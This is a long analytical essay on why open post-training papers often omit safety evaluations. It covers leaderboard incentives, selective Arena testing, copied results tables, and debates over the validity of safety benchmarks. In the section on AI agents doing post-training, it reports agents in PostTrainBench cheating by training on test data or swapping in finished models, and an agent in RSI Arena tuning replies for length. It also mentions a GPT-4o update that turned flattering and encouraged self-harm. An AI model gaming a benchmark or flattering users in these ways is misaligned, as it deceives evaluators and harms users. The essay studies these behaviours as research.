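Critics of benchmarking have long argued that it shapes what researchers choose to do. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of this literature, draws on Koch and Peterson, who describe a field where only record accuracy earns a prestigious publication. In such a field, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". They partly blame narrow benchmarks for the decline of older methods, such as support vector machines, after deep learning took off around 2014. Deep learning improves reliably with more data and computing power, so it suited the tests. Koch and Peterson object to the benchmarks' narrowness, and they name safety as well as accuracy among the values a benchmark can prioritize, so a field could in principle compete on safety scores too.

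*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that community habits and the choice of tasks can favor some kinds of model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that adding more benchmarks doesn't necessarily help, because researchers can then pick the ones on which their own model does best. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) holds that evaluations steer how developers optimize later models, and *Position* (2026) complains that the field judges work by its benchmark numbers rather than its ideas.

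These works are mainly researchers' arguments about their own field, and they don't measure what reviewers reward. The closest evidence on post-training comes from the abstracts that Chehbouni and colleagues examined, whose wording favors performance over safety. That fits the first premise, though authors may choose their words for many reasons.

The second premise is easier to check. Arena-Hard needs only 500 prompts and a judge model, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard's results and Chatbot Arena's human rankings. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when ten AI agents each post-trained the same base model and human visitors voted on the results. They compared each benchmark's ranking of the ten models with the voters' ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. WildBench, a chat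 benchmark with a judge model, scored 0.95 and Arena-Hard 0.85, while a 2026 mathematics competition scored 0.10. Authors who want an assistant that people like therefore have a good reason to report a chat score.

### How one table becomes the next

Papers on preference optimization usually present results in a table with a row for each method and a column for each benchmark. A team with a new method can copy the older rows and add its own. Dong and colleagues, for example, copied Zephyr's MT-Bench score. Copying saves a lot of work and lets readers see at once whether the new method scores higher.

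Reusing results tables from earlier papers also keeps the old columns in place. A team that wants to add an unsafe rate has to obtain every older model and run the safety test on it. Otherwise the new column has one number and blanks for the older models, and readers can't tell whether an unsafe rate of 12% is good for a model of that kind. Reporting the number may only lead to awkward questions, whereas a paper without the column looks complete. No one appears to have counted how often papers reuse earlier tables, so it is unclear how much this habit contributes to the omission.

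### Chat scores pushed too far

Competition on one number also encourages authors to push it as high as they can. Nathan Lambert, who later helped build Olmo 3's post-training, complained about this in a spring 2024 Interconnects essay, *How RLHF works, part 2*. He thought that methods such as DPO, done well, made models more pleasant to use and added a few percentage points on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, but that many teams doing much the same thing went too far and published "obviously meaningless" scores. He wrote that no preference training at the time could make a 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4, yet some papers reported that it had. His examples include scores from the papers on Direct Nash Optimization and Self-Rewarding Language Models, and from models by the companies Snorkel AI and Contextual.

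Lambert first points to the training data. In most popular preference datasets, GPT-4 chose the better answer, and it favors long answers written in a style like its own. Preference optimization makes models more likely to write that way. Since GPT-4 also judges MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, its preferences can determine both the training labels and the test scores. The teams with the most implausible results tended to filter data with a reward model and then train repeatedly on synthetic feedback, which amplifies the effect. The maintainers of AlpacaEval and WildBench responded by correcting their scores for length.

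People sometimes want longer answers. Lambert cites Starling Beta as an example of the trade-off done well. It rose ten places in Chatbot Arena after reinforcement learning against a reward model. Its answers grew longer, and human voters liked them. Length still mattered in Huang and colleagues' 2026 vote, where the longer answer won 72% of the comparisons that had a winner. When the researchers gave the agents the votes and three more days of training, one agent concluded that length was "the only lever" and changed its system prompt and training answers to encourage longer replies.

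Lambert was writing about inflated chat scores and did not accuse anyone of dropping safety tests to get them. But his essay weakens one rival explanation, that open developers lacked the know-how. He describes basic safety preference data as easy to make, with refusals marked as the better answer to dangerous requests and the worse answer to harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

The essay also helps explain how a careful team can miss a safety problem. Dong and colleagues could reject their highest-scoring chat version because they had also measured its academic abilities, but none of their tests would have shown a rise in the unsafe rate.

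### Picking the best of many variants

Leaderboards can influence a model even after training, when developers choose which version to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined this using Chatbot Arena records covering 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Researchers at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site, led the work. They found that some developers could test several unnamed variants in private and publish only the one they preferred. From January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic labs.

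The top places bring publicity, and developers compete hard for them. Google took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on November 20, and Google regained it a day later with a new version of Gemini.

Picking the highest of several scores helps in two ways, and much of the dispute that followed comes from mixing them up. One is luck. Suppose a developer enters 50 identical models and each gets $n$ votes against evenly matched opponents. The typical error in each score, on the Arena's scale, is about

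$$s = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}},$$

or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 such scores will on average be 2.25 times that error above the true value, which is about 14 points. The other source of gain is real variation. If the variants' true scores differ with a standard deviation of 25 points, the best of 27 will be about 50 points better than the average one, and that advantage will last.

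*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated the combined effect but reports its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Its live experiments found smaller differences. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

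LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the rough estimate above, and say it fades as new votes arrive. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. The operators also point out that both copies of the identical model scored within the margin of error. They say any developer may test variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

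The operators have the better argument about how large the gain from luck is. But Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought their first public response missed the more important point. He argued that if companies can test dozens of models and publish only the winner, the site is "very actively incentivizing models to game the system".

The dispute over how much of the gain is luck hardly matters for safety. Even if all of it reflects a real improvement in what voters like, a developer choosing among 27 variants by votes alone will ignore any differences in how they respond to harmful requests, and has a reason to drop a safer variant that scores 20 points lower. This is an inference, since the study collected no safety results for the variants.

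The two sides also disagree about how much Arena data open developers receive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of it, OpenAI 20.4%, and all 41 fully open-source models together 8.9%. LMArena replies that open models account for 40.9%. Most of the gap arises because LMArena also counts models with downloadable weights, such as Llama and Gemma, as open. The study estimates that those models received 29.7%, which brings its total for open models to 38.6%.

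The evidence about private testing comes from large companies, and the groups that publish full recipes had little part in that testing. In an experiment closer to those groups' situation, the Cohere team trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on Arena-Hard against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Share of Arena data in training | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU (general knowledge) |
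|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge declined slightly. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard is a fixed test scored by a judge model, so the result is weak evidence about the live site. That objection is fair for claims about Chatbot Arena, but open recipes often report Arena-Hard itself, and the experiment shows how much a team can gain on that benchmark by matching its training data to the test.

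### What safer answers earn on a chat test

A simple example shows how a chat score treats safety training. Suppose a test has 500 harmless prompts and the judge counts every refusal as a loss. If a model refuses a share $o$ of the prompts and wins a share $w$ of those it answers, its win rate is

$$W = (1 - o)\,w.$$

A hypothetical model answers all 500 prompts and wins 250, for a win rate of 50%. Its developers then add safety data, and the new version refuses 2% of the harmless prompts, or ten of them. It would have won about five of those, so its win rate drops to 49%. The table adds a third version, whose ideal safety training causes no needless refusals. It also includes made-up unsafe rates from a separate set of harmful requests.

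| Version | Harmless prompts refused | Wins | Win rate | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 0 | 250 | 50% | 30% |
| Safety data, some over-refusal | 10 | 245 | 49% | 5% |
| Safety data, no over-refusal | 0 | 250 | 50% | 5% |

The formula omits the unsafe rate because the test has no harmful prompts. The ideal version helps with far fewer harmful requests than the original but scores exactly the same. The more realistic version loses one percentage point, or about seven points on the Arena's scale.

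That loss is too small to notice in a single comparison, because with 500 prompts, chance alone can easily move a win rate four points in either direction. It could matter more to a team that compares dozens of versions and keeps the highest scorer, because needless refusals always lower the score. Safety data can also raise a chat score, as it did in Ettinger and colleagues' SFT experiments.

The third premise therefore combines a well-supported claim with a poorly supported one. A chat test made up of harmless prompts gives no credit for safer answers to harmful requests, because it contains none. There is much less evidence that safety work lowers a paper's standing. *RLHF Workflow* passed peer review without a safety result for its final model, so at least one journal did not require one, but that doesn't show that reviewers would have marked the paper down for including it. Researchers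 could test the claim at conferences that publish their reviews, by comparing the scores and comments for similar papers with and without safety results.

### From chat to mathematics, code and agents

Chat scores don't seem to be the whole explanation, because the problem has persisted even though leading developers have moved on to other targets. The 2026 recipes that Interconnects reviews concentrate on reasoning, coding and agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). GLM-5 goes through separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. Kimi K2.5 trains on text and images together, across coding, vision, reasoning and agent tasks. These are descriptions of training, and a count of the benchmarks that papers report would be better evidence. But the evaluation in *RSI Arena* also focuses mostly on other skills, with only four of its 16 capability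 benchmarks covering chat or following instructions.

This shift removes part of the incentive argument. Over-refusal slightly lowers scores on chat benchmarks, but it has almost no effect on scores in competition mathematics, because the problems don't sound dangerous. Safer answers to harmful requests still earn no credit on either kind of test.

The newer tests are also easy to mark, because a program can often do it, while a safety test usually needs a judge. A broader version of the explanation still holds. Authors report whatever the current standard comparison includes, and safety was missing from the chat tables and is often missing from their replacements.

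### When AI agents do the post-training

Some of the newest benchmarks score AI agents on how well they post-train a model, and their written goals make the incentives unusually easy to see. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent one of four small base models, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single GPU. The agent's stated goal is "maximum performance" on the target. The overall score covers seven benchmarks and gives more weight to those where the base models score closer to their developers' own finished versions.

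| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 22.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 22.5% |
| HealthBench-Easy | Medical conversations | 18.4% |
| HumanEval | Coding | 10.6% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 9.4% |
| Arena-Hard Writing | Creative writing, with a judge model | 9.0% |
| BFCL | Calling software functions | 7.5% |

None of the seven benchmarks tests whether a model helps with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones, and the one chat benchmark has a weight of only 9%. The medical benchmark comes closest to measuring safety, but the researchers chose questions graded on completeness, with at most two negative criteria each, so it mostly rewards what an answer includes.

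Rank and colleagues do take safety seriously. They list it first among the gains from post-training, and they spend much of the paper on agents that cheat. A judge model checked each run for training on test data and for swapping in a finished model, and agents caught doing either got the base model's score. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest overall score, also had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues propose future tests of whether agents would evade oversight or plant hidden behavior in the models they train. These checks and proposals all concern the agent's conduct, and the benchmark doesn't test whether the model an agent produces would help someone with a dangerous request.

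The omission also affects the comparison with human developers. One agent trained Google's Gemma 3 4B base model to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's finished version. Rank and colleagues caution that developers like Google train for many goals at once, including safety, whereas the agent had only one. The comparison doesn't credit developers for safety work or penalize agents for ignoring it. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page nevertheless describes the score as reflecting "broad post-training competence".

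Other teams have adopted PostTrainBench as a standard. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised PostTrainBench scores, including DataMaster, AutoTrainess and ANDES. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports the same seven columns and includes the base model and the official finished model for comparison. On one 4-billion-parameter base model, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. The table still has no safety column eight months after the benchmark appeared, so teams are again copying columns from earlier work, this time with a new set of tests.

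*RSI Arena* set a broader goal, asking each agent to build the strongest model it could in six days with 1,000 GPU-hours, for evaluation on unseen data and by people. The instructions named no benchmark and didn't mention safety, but Huang and colleagues also ran four safety benchmarks on the resulting models. Scores varied widely on StrongREJECT, where a higher score means that the model's answers would be more use to someone trying to do harm. The base model scored 16.9. Three of the trained models did worse, at 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4, while the other seven improved, scoring 12.2 or lower.

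Agents can do much better when safety is the target. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 agents post-train small models to fix ten problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, the agents worked to raise scores on three to five safety benchmarks. The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

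$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

Chen and colleagues combine these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent can't make up for a neglected benchmark with gains on the others. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 average 0.53 but have a geometric mean of 0. The researchers also disqualify any method that clearly damages knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. The best methods improved results on all ten problems, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

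The two experiments used different models, budgets and instructions, so they aren't a controlled comparison. Together they still support the core of the incentive argument, because safety improved consistently when it was a target and results were mixed when it was left out of the goal. They are weaker evidence about human authors, who have reputations, employers and views of their own.

### Why some teams report safety anyway

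The main objection is that those human motives can't by themselves explain why some teams report safety results and others don't, because every open developer faces the same reviewers and leaderboards. Ettinger and colleagues still published results on ten safety benchmarks for Olmo 3, including a jailbreak test on which their 7B Think model did badly. Spare capacity doesn't explain the difference well either. Lambert said on Interconnects that Olmo 3's post-training was already pushing against the limits of what the institute could organize.

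A defender of the incentive argument can reply that different kinds of work are rewarded for different results. On this view, authors report the numbers needed to support their main claim, so Chehbouni and colleagues' audit reports safety results and *RLHF Workflow* reports chat scores for its training method. A research institute that releases a complete family of models makes a broader claim than a paper about one training method, and its readers expect a broader set of tests.

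This version fits the known cases better, but no case could count against it if a missing safety result is taken to show that authors had no incentive to report one, and a published result to show that they did. To be testable, it needs to make predictions that could fail. One is that the same team will report safety for a major model release and omit it from a methods paper. Another is that published safety results will be better than the results outsiders get when they test models whose developers published none. Olmo 3's poor jailbreak result is evidence against the second prediction, but it is only one case.

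Tunstall and colleagues attributed Zephyr's omission of safety to the difficulty of making safety data, and didn't mention reviewers or rankings. Other teams may have copied the columns of an earlier table without thinking about rewards. Published papers look the same whether a team withheld a bad safety result, which would be a response to incentives, or never thought of running a safety test, which would be habit. Asking authors whether they ran safety tests that they didn't publish would be an easy way to tell the two apart.

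## The view that leaving safety out can be justified

Developers may leave safety results out of a paper for reasons unrelated to incentives. They may think that safety testing falls outside the paper's subject, that safety is the job of whoever deploys the model, or that the available tests are too poor to be worth running. All three arguments have some truth.

### Research models and products

Researchers who compare two training methods keep everything else the same and report the ability the methods are meant to improve. On this view, a safety test belongs in a paper about safety, and an experimental model is not a product. Zephyr's developers took roughly this position when they left safety out.

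Mistral AI, the French company that made Zephyr's base model, also took this view. In 2023 the researcher Paul Röttger, who also led the work on XSTest, posted some of Mistral 7B's answers. The company later added a note to its release page, which 404 Media found in an archived copy. In the note, Mistral describes the chat version, Mistral 7B Instruct, as a "quick demonstration that the base model can be easily fine-tuned" and says the model "does not have any moderation mechanism". The company also says it hopes to work with the community on guardrails.

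The argument about method is mistaken because researchers can measure safety without changing what they test. A drug trial changes only the drug but still records side effects. Similarly, in *RLHF Workflow*, Dong and colleagues ran six academic benchmarks to check whether chat training had damaged other abilities. They could also have measured the same models' rate of unsafe responses without making the experiment any less controlled.

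Whether a model is a product depends on what people do with it after release, and there is good evidence that people build on research models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested 13 open models, including four widely used assistants. Three years after the "quick demonstration", one of the four was a later version of Mistral 7B Instruct. Six others were popular third-party fine-tunes of existing models, some for finance or medicine. Developers also reuse recipes and data. The Allen Institute for AI used its Tülu 3 recipe again for OLMo 2, and Hugging Face lists more than 200 models trained on HH-RLHF.

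*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern more generally. Open models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a harmful result. To illustrate the scale, the paper cites gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with over 3 million downloads a month. Because a large company released it, its download count is weak evidence about typical research models. Latif and colleagues cite an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that open models handle about 70% of all the text that language models process. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run these models, which is a reason for some caution about the figure.

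There is less evidence on deployment. A download doesn't show whether a model ended up in a product, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers struggle to track open models once they spread. Many research models probably have no serious users. But developers can't know this at release, and if they are wrong, they can't withdraw the copies already on other people's computers. OpenAI, by contrast, restored the previous version of GPT-4o when outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made the model excessively flattering and had led it to encourage self-harm.

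Limited scope is a fair reason to leave out a safety test when the paper states the limit and the model is plainly an experiment. It is a weaker reason when a team releases a ready-to-use assistant and promotes it by comparing its chat score with those of established assistants, as Zephyr's developers did with Llama 2 Chat. A critic of Mistral quoted on Slashdot complained that "safety was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms", and that a company sharing an unmoderated model on purpose should say so. Mistral later said in a note that the model was unmoderated, but did not report a safety evaluation.

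### Filters, licenses and the user's choice

Other developers accept that safety matters but place it outside the model. In *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), Mistral AI wrote that "system level guardrails are critical to protecting downstream deployments". The product is a separate classifier that sorts text into nine categories, and the company invites customers to adapt it to their own "applications and safety standards". The company's earlier paper, *Mistral 7B*, similarly explains how to "optionally enforce output constraints" through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation.

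There is a serious argument for leaving safety out. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, hold that safety arises from how systems, users and circumstances interact. The ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help someone do harm. A novelist, a hospital and a children's charity would reasonably want different refusals from the same model, so a developer who sets one level of refusal for everybody will get it wrong for some.

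Even judge models disagree about how cautious a model should be. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judge models assess GPT-4o Mini's answers to questions about automated decisions and regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The other judges were much more permissive.

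Dividing the work this way makes sense for a hosted chatbot, because one company controls the model, the filters and the accounts. With open weights, no single company controls all three. Casper and colleagues point out that a filter is a separate program, which anyone running the model can leave out, and that no one can monitor all the copies. Latif and colleagues trained a model with a safety prompt and then tested it without one, because developers can't assume that users will add guardrails.

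Updates don't reach open models automatically. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2411* page, the company has replaced its 2024 classifier with a newer one that has revised categories for dangerous content, crime and jailbreaks. Customers of the service can switch to the new classifier, but a copy of Mistral 7B on a laptop stays as it was.

Terms of use have similar limits. Under its research license, Mistral AI requires a separate license for any purpose that the agreement doesn't expressly allow. This gives the company grounds to act against a user it knows about, but doesn't change how the model responds. Mistral 7B has an Apache 2.0 license, which doesn't restrict what people use it for.

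A defender can reply that safety training inside the model isn't permanent either. Casper and colleagues agree that a sufficiently determined user can undo the safeguards of any open model. An unsafe rate measured at release is therefore weak evidence of what such a user could do, but it does describe the model for people who run it unmodified.

Deployers also need the model's unsafe rate to do the job they have under this argument. Suppose a company expects 1,000 harmful requests and has a filter that blocks 90% of unsafe answers. If the model helps with 30% of the requests, it produces 300 unsafe answers and 30 get through. If it helps with 5%, it produces 50 and five get through. The real numbers would depend on whether the filter misses the same kinds of answer that the model gets wrong, but the company can't start the calculation without the model's own rate.

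The deployer argument is therefore a good reason to let models differ in how much they refuse, but not to skip measuring it. A developer who deliberately trains a model to refuse very little can still publish its unsafe rate, and people choosing filters for that model would especially need it.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

The third defence is that safety scores measure so little that leaving them out loses nothing. Its best support comes from *Safetywashing* by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), a study led by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The title is their word for cases in which "capability improvements are misrepresented as safety advancements". They wanted better safety benchmarks, but a developer could use their results as an excuse to skip them.

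They began by giving each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They collected the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then computed

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij},$$

where $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled result on test $j$. The weights $w_j$ are the ones that spread the models out as far as possible, a standard technique called principal component analysis. This one number captured about 71% of the variation across all 12 tests. It ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for a half-billion-parameter Qwen model.

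Next, they ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. With no ties, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so the sum is 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. A safety ranking in exactly the reverse order would give −1.

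For comparison, the average correlation between capability tests was 0.675. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low. The table shows some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Overseeing stronger models, through questions on long texts | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.822 |
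| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Agreement with human preferences | 0.787 |
| GPQA | Overseeing stronger models, through graduate-level science | 0.777 |
| Chatbot Arena | Agreement with human preferences | 0.621 |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.285 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests | −0.314 |
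| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias when the facts are unclear | −0.373 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.875 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability. A developer could raise the scores in the upper part of the table just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues argue that such scores come to be taken for safety progress through researchers' reputations, companies' public relations and grant applications. They recommend that every new safety benchmark be published with its correlation with capability, and that developers claim better safety only when safety has improved by more than capability alone would explain.

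The criticism doesn't apply to several benchmarks, including the kind most relevant here. Scores on all three HarmBench tests, which used different sets of jailbreaks, correlated negatively with capability, between −0.284 and −0.428. More capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to persuade to help with harmful requests. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues point out, but it does rule out the complaint that the test only measures capability. The criticism does apply to TruthfulQA, which both Zephyr and *RLHF Workflow* report.

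The method compares models of very different sizes, while a team testing its SFT, DPO and final models, all from one base, compares models that differ much less in capability. This is another reason not to apply the method's results too directly to recipes. Ren and colleagues accept that the team's kind of comparison can isolate a safety property. Their example is calibration, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. But they don't trust researchers to keep making such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular.

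### Later tests of the same criticism

In a broader check of 53 models and 56 benchmarks, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether benchmarks on the same subject rank models similarly. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability than to each other. BBQ's accuracy score, one of its two scores, behaved more like a reasoning test than a bias test, and it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

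Refusal and over-refusal were the exceptions. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too, and neither tendency simply reflected capability. Desai and colleagues also tried to predict how a model would do on individual prompts. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions based on one shared ability with predictions based on two separate abilities. Using two abilities improved the predictions more for refusal and over-refusal than for any other combination of subjects. This supports reporting the two rates separately, as does the K2-V2 example from *Olmo 3*.

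Agent benchmarks show how badly a score can go wrong. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches everything and is right a fraction $\pi$ of the time, so

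$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

R-Judge has $\pi = 0.527$, which gives 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

Wang and colleagues also found that three agent benchmarks ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B came first for declining harmful tasks and last for recognizing harmless records. Those two skills appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers tested 18. After adjusting for general knowledge, they still found a correlation of 0.72 between refusing harmful tasks as an agent and resisting jailbreaks in chat. The uncertainty is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the result suggests that willingness to help with harm is a real trait that different tests can detect.

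### When judges disagree about the same answer

Someone also has to decide which answers to a benchmark are unsafe, and the measurement defence is strongest on this point. Khan and Hadfield-Menell combined each set of prompts from five safety benchmarks with each benchmark's scoring method and tried every combination on their 13 models. They generated each answer only once, so any difference between scorers on one set of prompts comes from the scoring. The table shows how the five scorers rated the same answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts.

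| Scoring method | What makes an answer unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It answers the question in some way | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It gives specific and convincing help | About 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It largely complies, against a written policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | About 12% |

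The same answers can therefore receive an unsafe rate of 12% or 97%, depending on the scorer. Across the whole experiment, a model's unsafe rate typically varied more when the scorer changed (a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points) than when the prompts changed (9.9 points). The scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small.

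Rankings were steadier at the extremes than in the middle. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination compared, while one finance model moved across nine places. The three least stable models were all fine-tuned for a particular field, so a single benchmark is a poor way to rank fine-tuned models. Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy.

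Other researchers measure disagreement between judges with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If each judge flags ten answers out of 100, and both flag only four of the same answers, they agree on 88. But two judges flagging 10% at random would agree on 82, so kappa is $(0.88 - 0.82)/0.18$, or 0.33.

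Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, ran seven judges on about 563,000 answers for the consulting firm PwC and measured an overall agreement (kappa) of 0.23. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.03, barely better than chance, to 0.67. The researchers discarded 45% of the answers to get labels they trusted. The judges agreed least on elaborate attacks spread over several messages, and the collection includes many of these, so agreement would probably be higher on plain harmful requests.

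Two other studies are more encouraging. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which covers models that look up documents before answering, found kappas of 0.47 to 0.66 between pairs of judges. The judges gave different absolute numbers, but the trends were generally consistent when averaged over many answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found judges more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on professional advice. Judges do best on the sort of comparison a recipe paper usually needs, which is whether training made a model more or less willing to help with plainly harmful requests.

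### Prompts that are too easy or unclear

Some safety tests no longer separate good models from each other. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analyzed the results of HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Three of its four sets of harmful prompts had average pass rates between 92% and 94%. With 100 prompts and a pass rate of 93%, the margin of error is about five points either way, so a difference of one or two points is too small to tell models apart. These tests may still expose a weak model, as Stewart and colleagues note, and a recipe with little safety training could easily produce one.

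The fourth set, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67% across 81 models, which left more room for differences between them. But a statistical model with separate abilities for refusing direct requests, requests with a long context and requests for copyrighted text predicted the results better than any version with a single ability to refuse. Copyright accounts for 100 of the 398 prompts in the analysis. A model that failed only those would score 75%, the same as a model that failed only 100 requests about weapons, cybercrime and other harms.

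Individual prompts can be faulty too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mislabeled items in the safety part of RM-Bench, a test for reward models that takes some of its prompts from XSTest. One prompt is a question about why brown rice cannot speak correct English. The answer labeled better invents a slang meaning for "brown rice", while the answer labeled worse correctly says that the question makes no sense.

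Yu and colleagues found broader gaps in their review of 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% test only risks researchers already know well, 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and only 34% list the risks they leave out. A refusal rate also doesn't account for how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts, which make up 0.05% of real queries, and 84.8% of sexual prompts, which make up 5.93%. By their formula, it would answer a self-harm request about once in 91,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110. Their table gives about one in 800 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.

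### What to do with weak measures

These faults are a good reason not to call one model safer than another based on a single score, but they don't justify publishing no safety results. Developers who leave out safety results as unreliable usually still report chat scores, which is inconsistent because chat scores have comparable faults. In Ren and colleagues' table, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena correlate with capability far more strongly than the jailbreak tests do. Dong and colleagues' two scores for one model showed that AlpacaEval results also depend on the judge's settings.

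A more useful response is to report several measures and their limits. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing, with every safety result, the full scoring setup, including the judge's version, its instructions and the threshold for calling an answer unsafe. They also suggest checking whether a conclusion holds under a different scorer. For a recipe, this could mean running two sets of harmful prompts and one over-refusal test on both the starting and final models, with two judges for each test. If one judge measures a fall in unsafe answers from 40% to 20% and the other a fall from 10% to 4%, readers learn little about the true rate but have good evidence that it fell. If the judges disagree on the direction, readers should know that.

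In Latif and colleagues' results for Olmo 3, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate give different estimates of how safe the finished Instruct model is, but both show a large improvement over the base model.

Desai and colleagues anticipated that people might use their findings to argue against safety evaluation. "Our intent is the opposite," they wrote.

### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement between this view and the incentive view is about values, such as how much a model should refuse and who should decide. The rest depends on three factual claims that researchers can test:

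1. Whether chat scores reflect safety. If voters and judge models mark down harmful answers, a good chat score is already partial evidence of a safe model, and a missing safety test costs less. On the incentive view, chat scores give almost no credit for safety, so a team can raise them while its model becomes more willing to help with harm.
2. Whether safety data is enough. A developer who has trained on thousands of refusals may regard a safety test as a formality. Critics reply that the data shows only what the developer intended, and that later stages or a poor mix of examples can cancel its effect.
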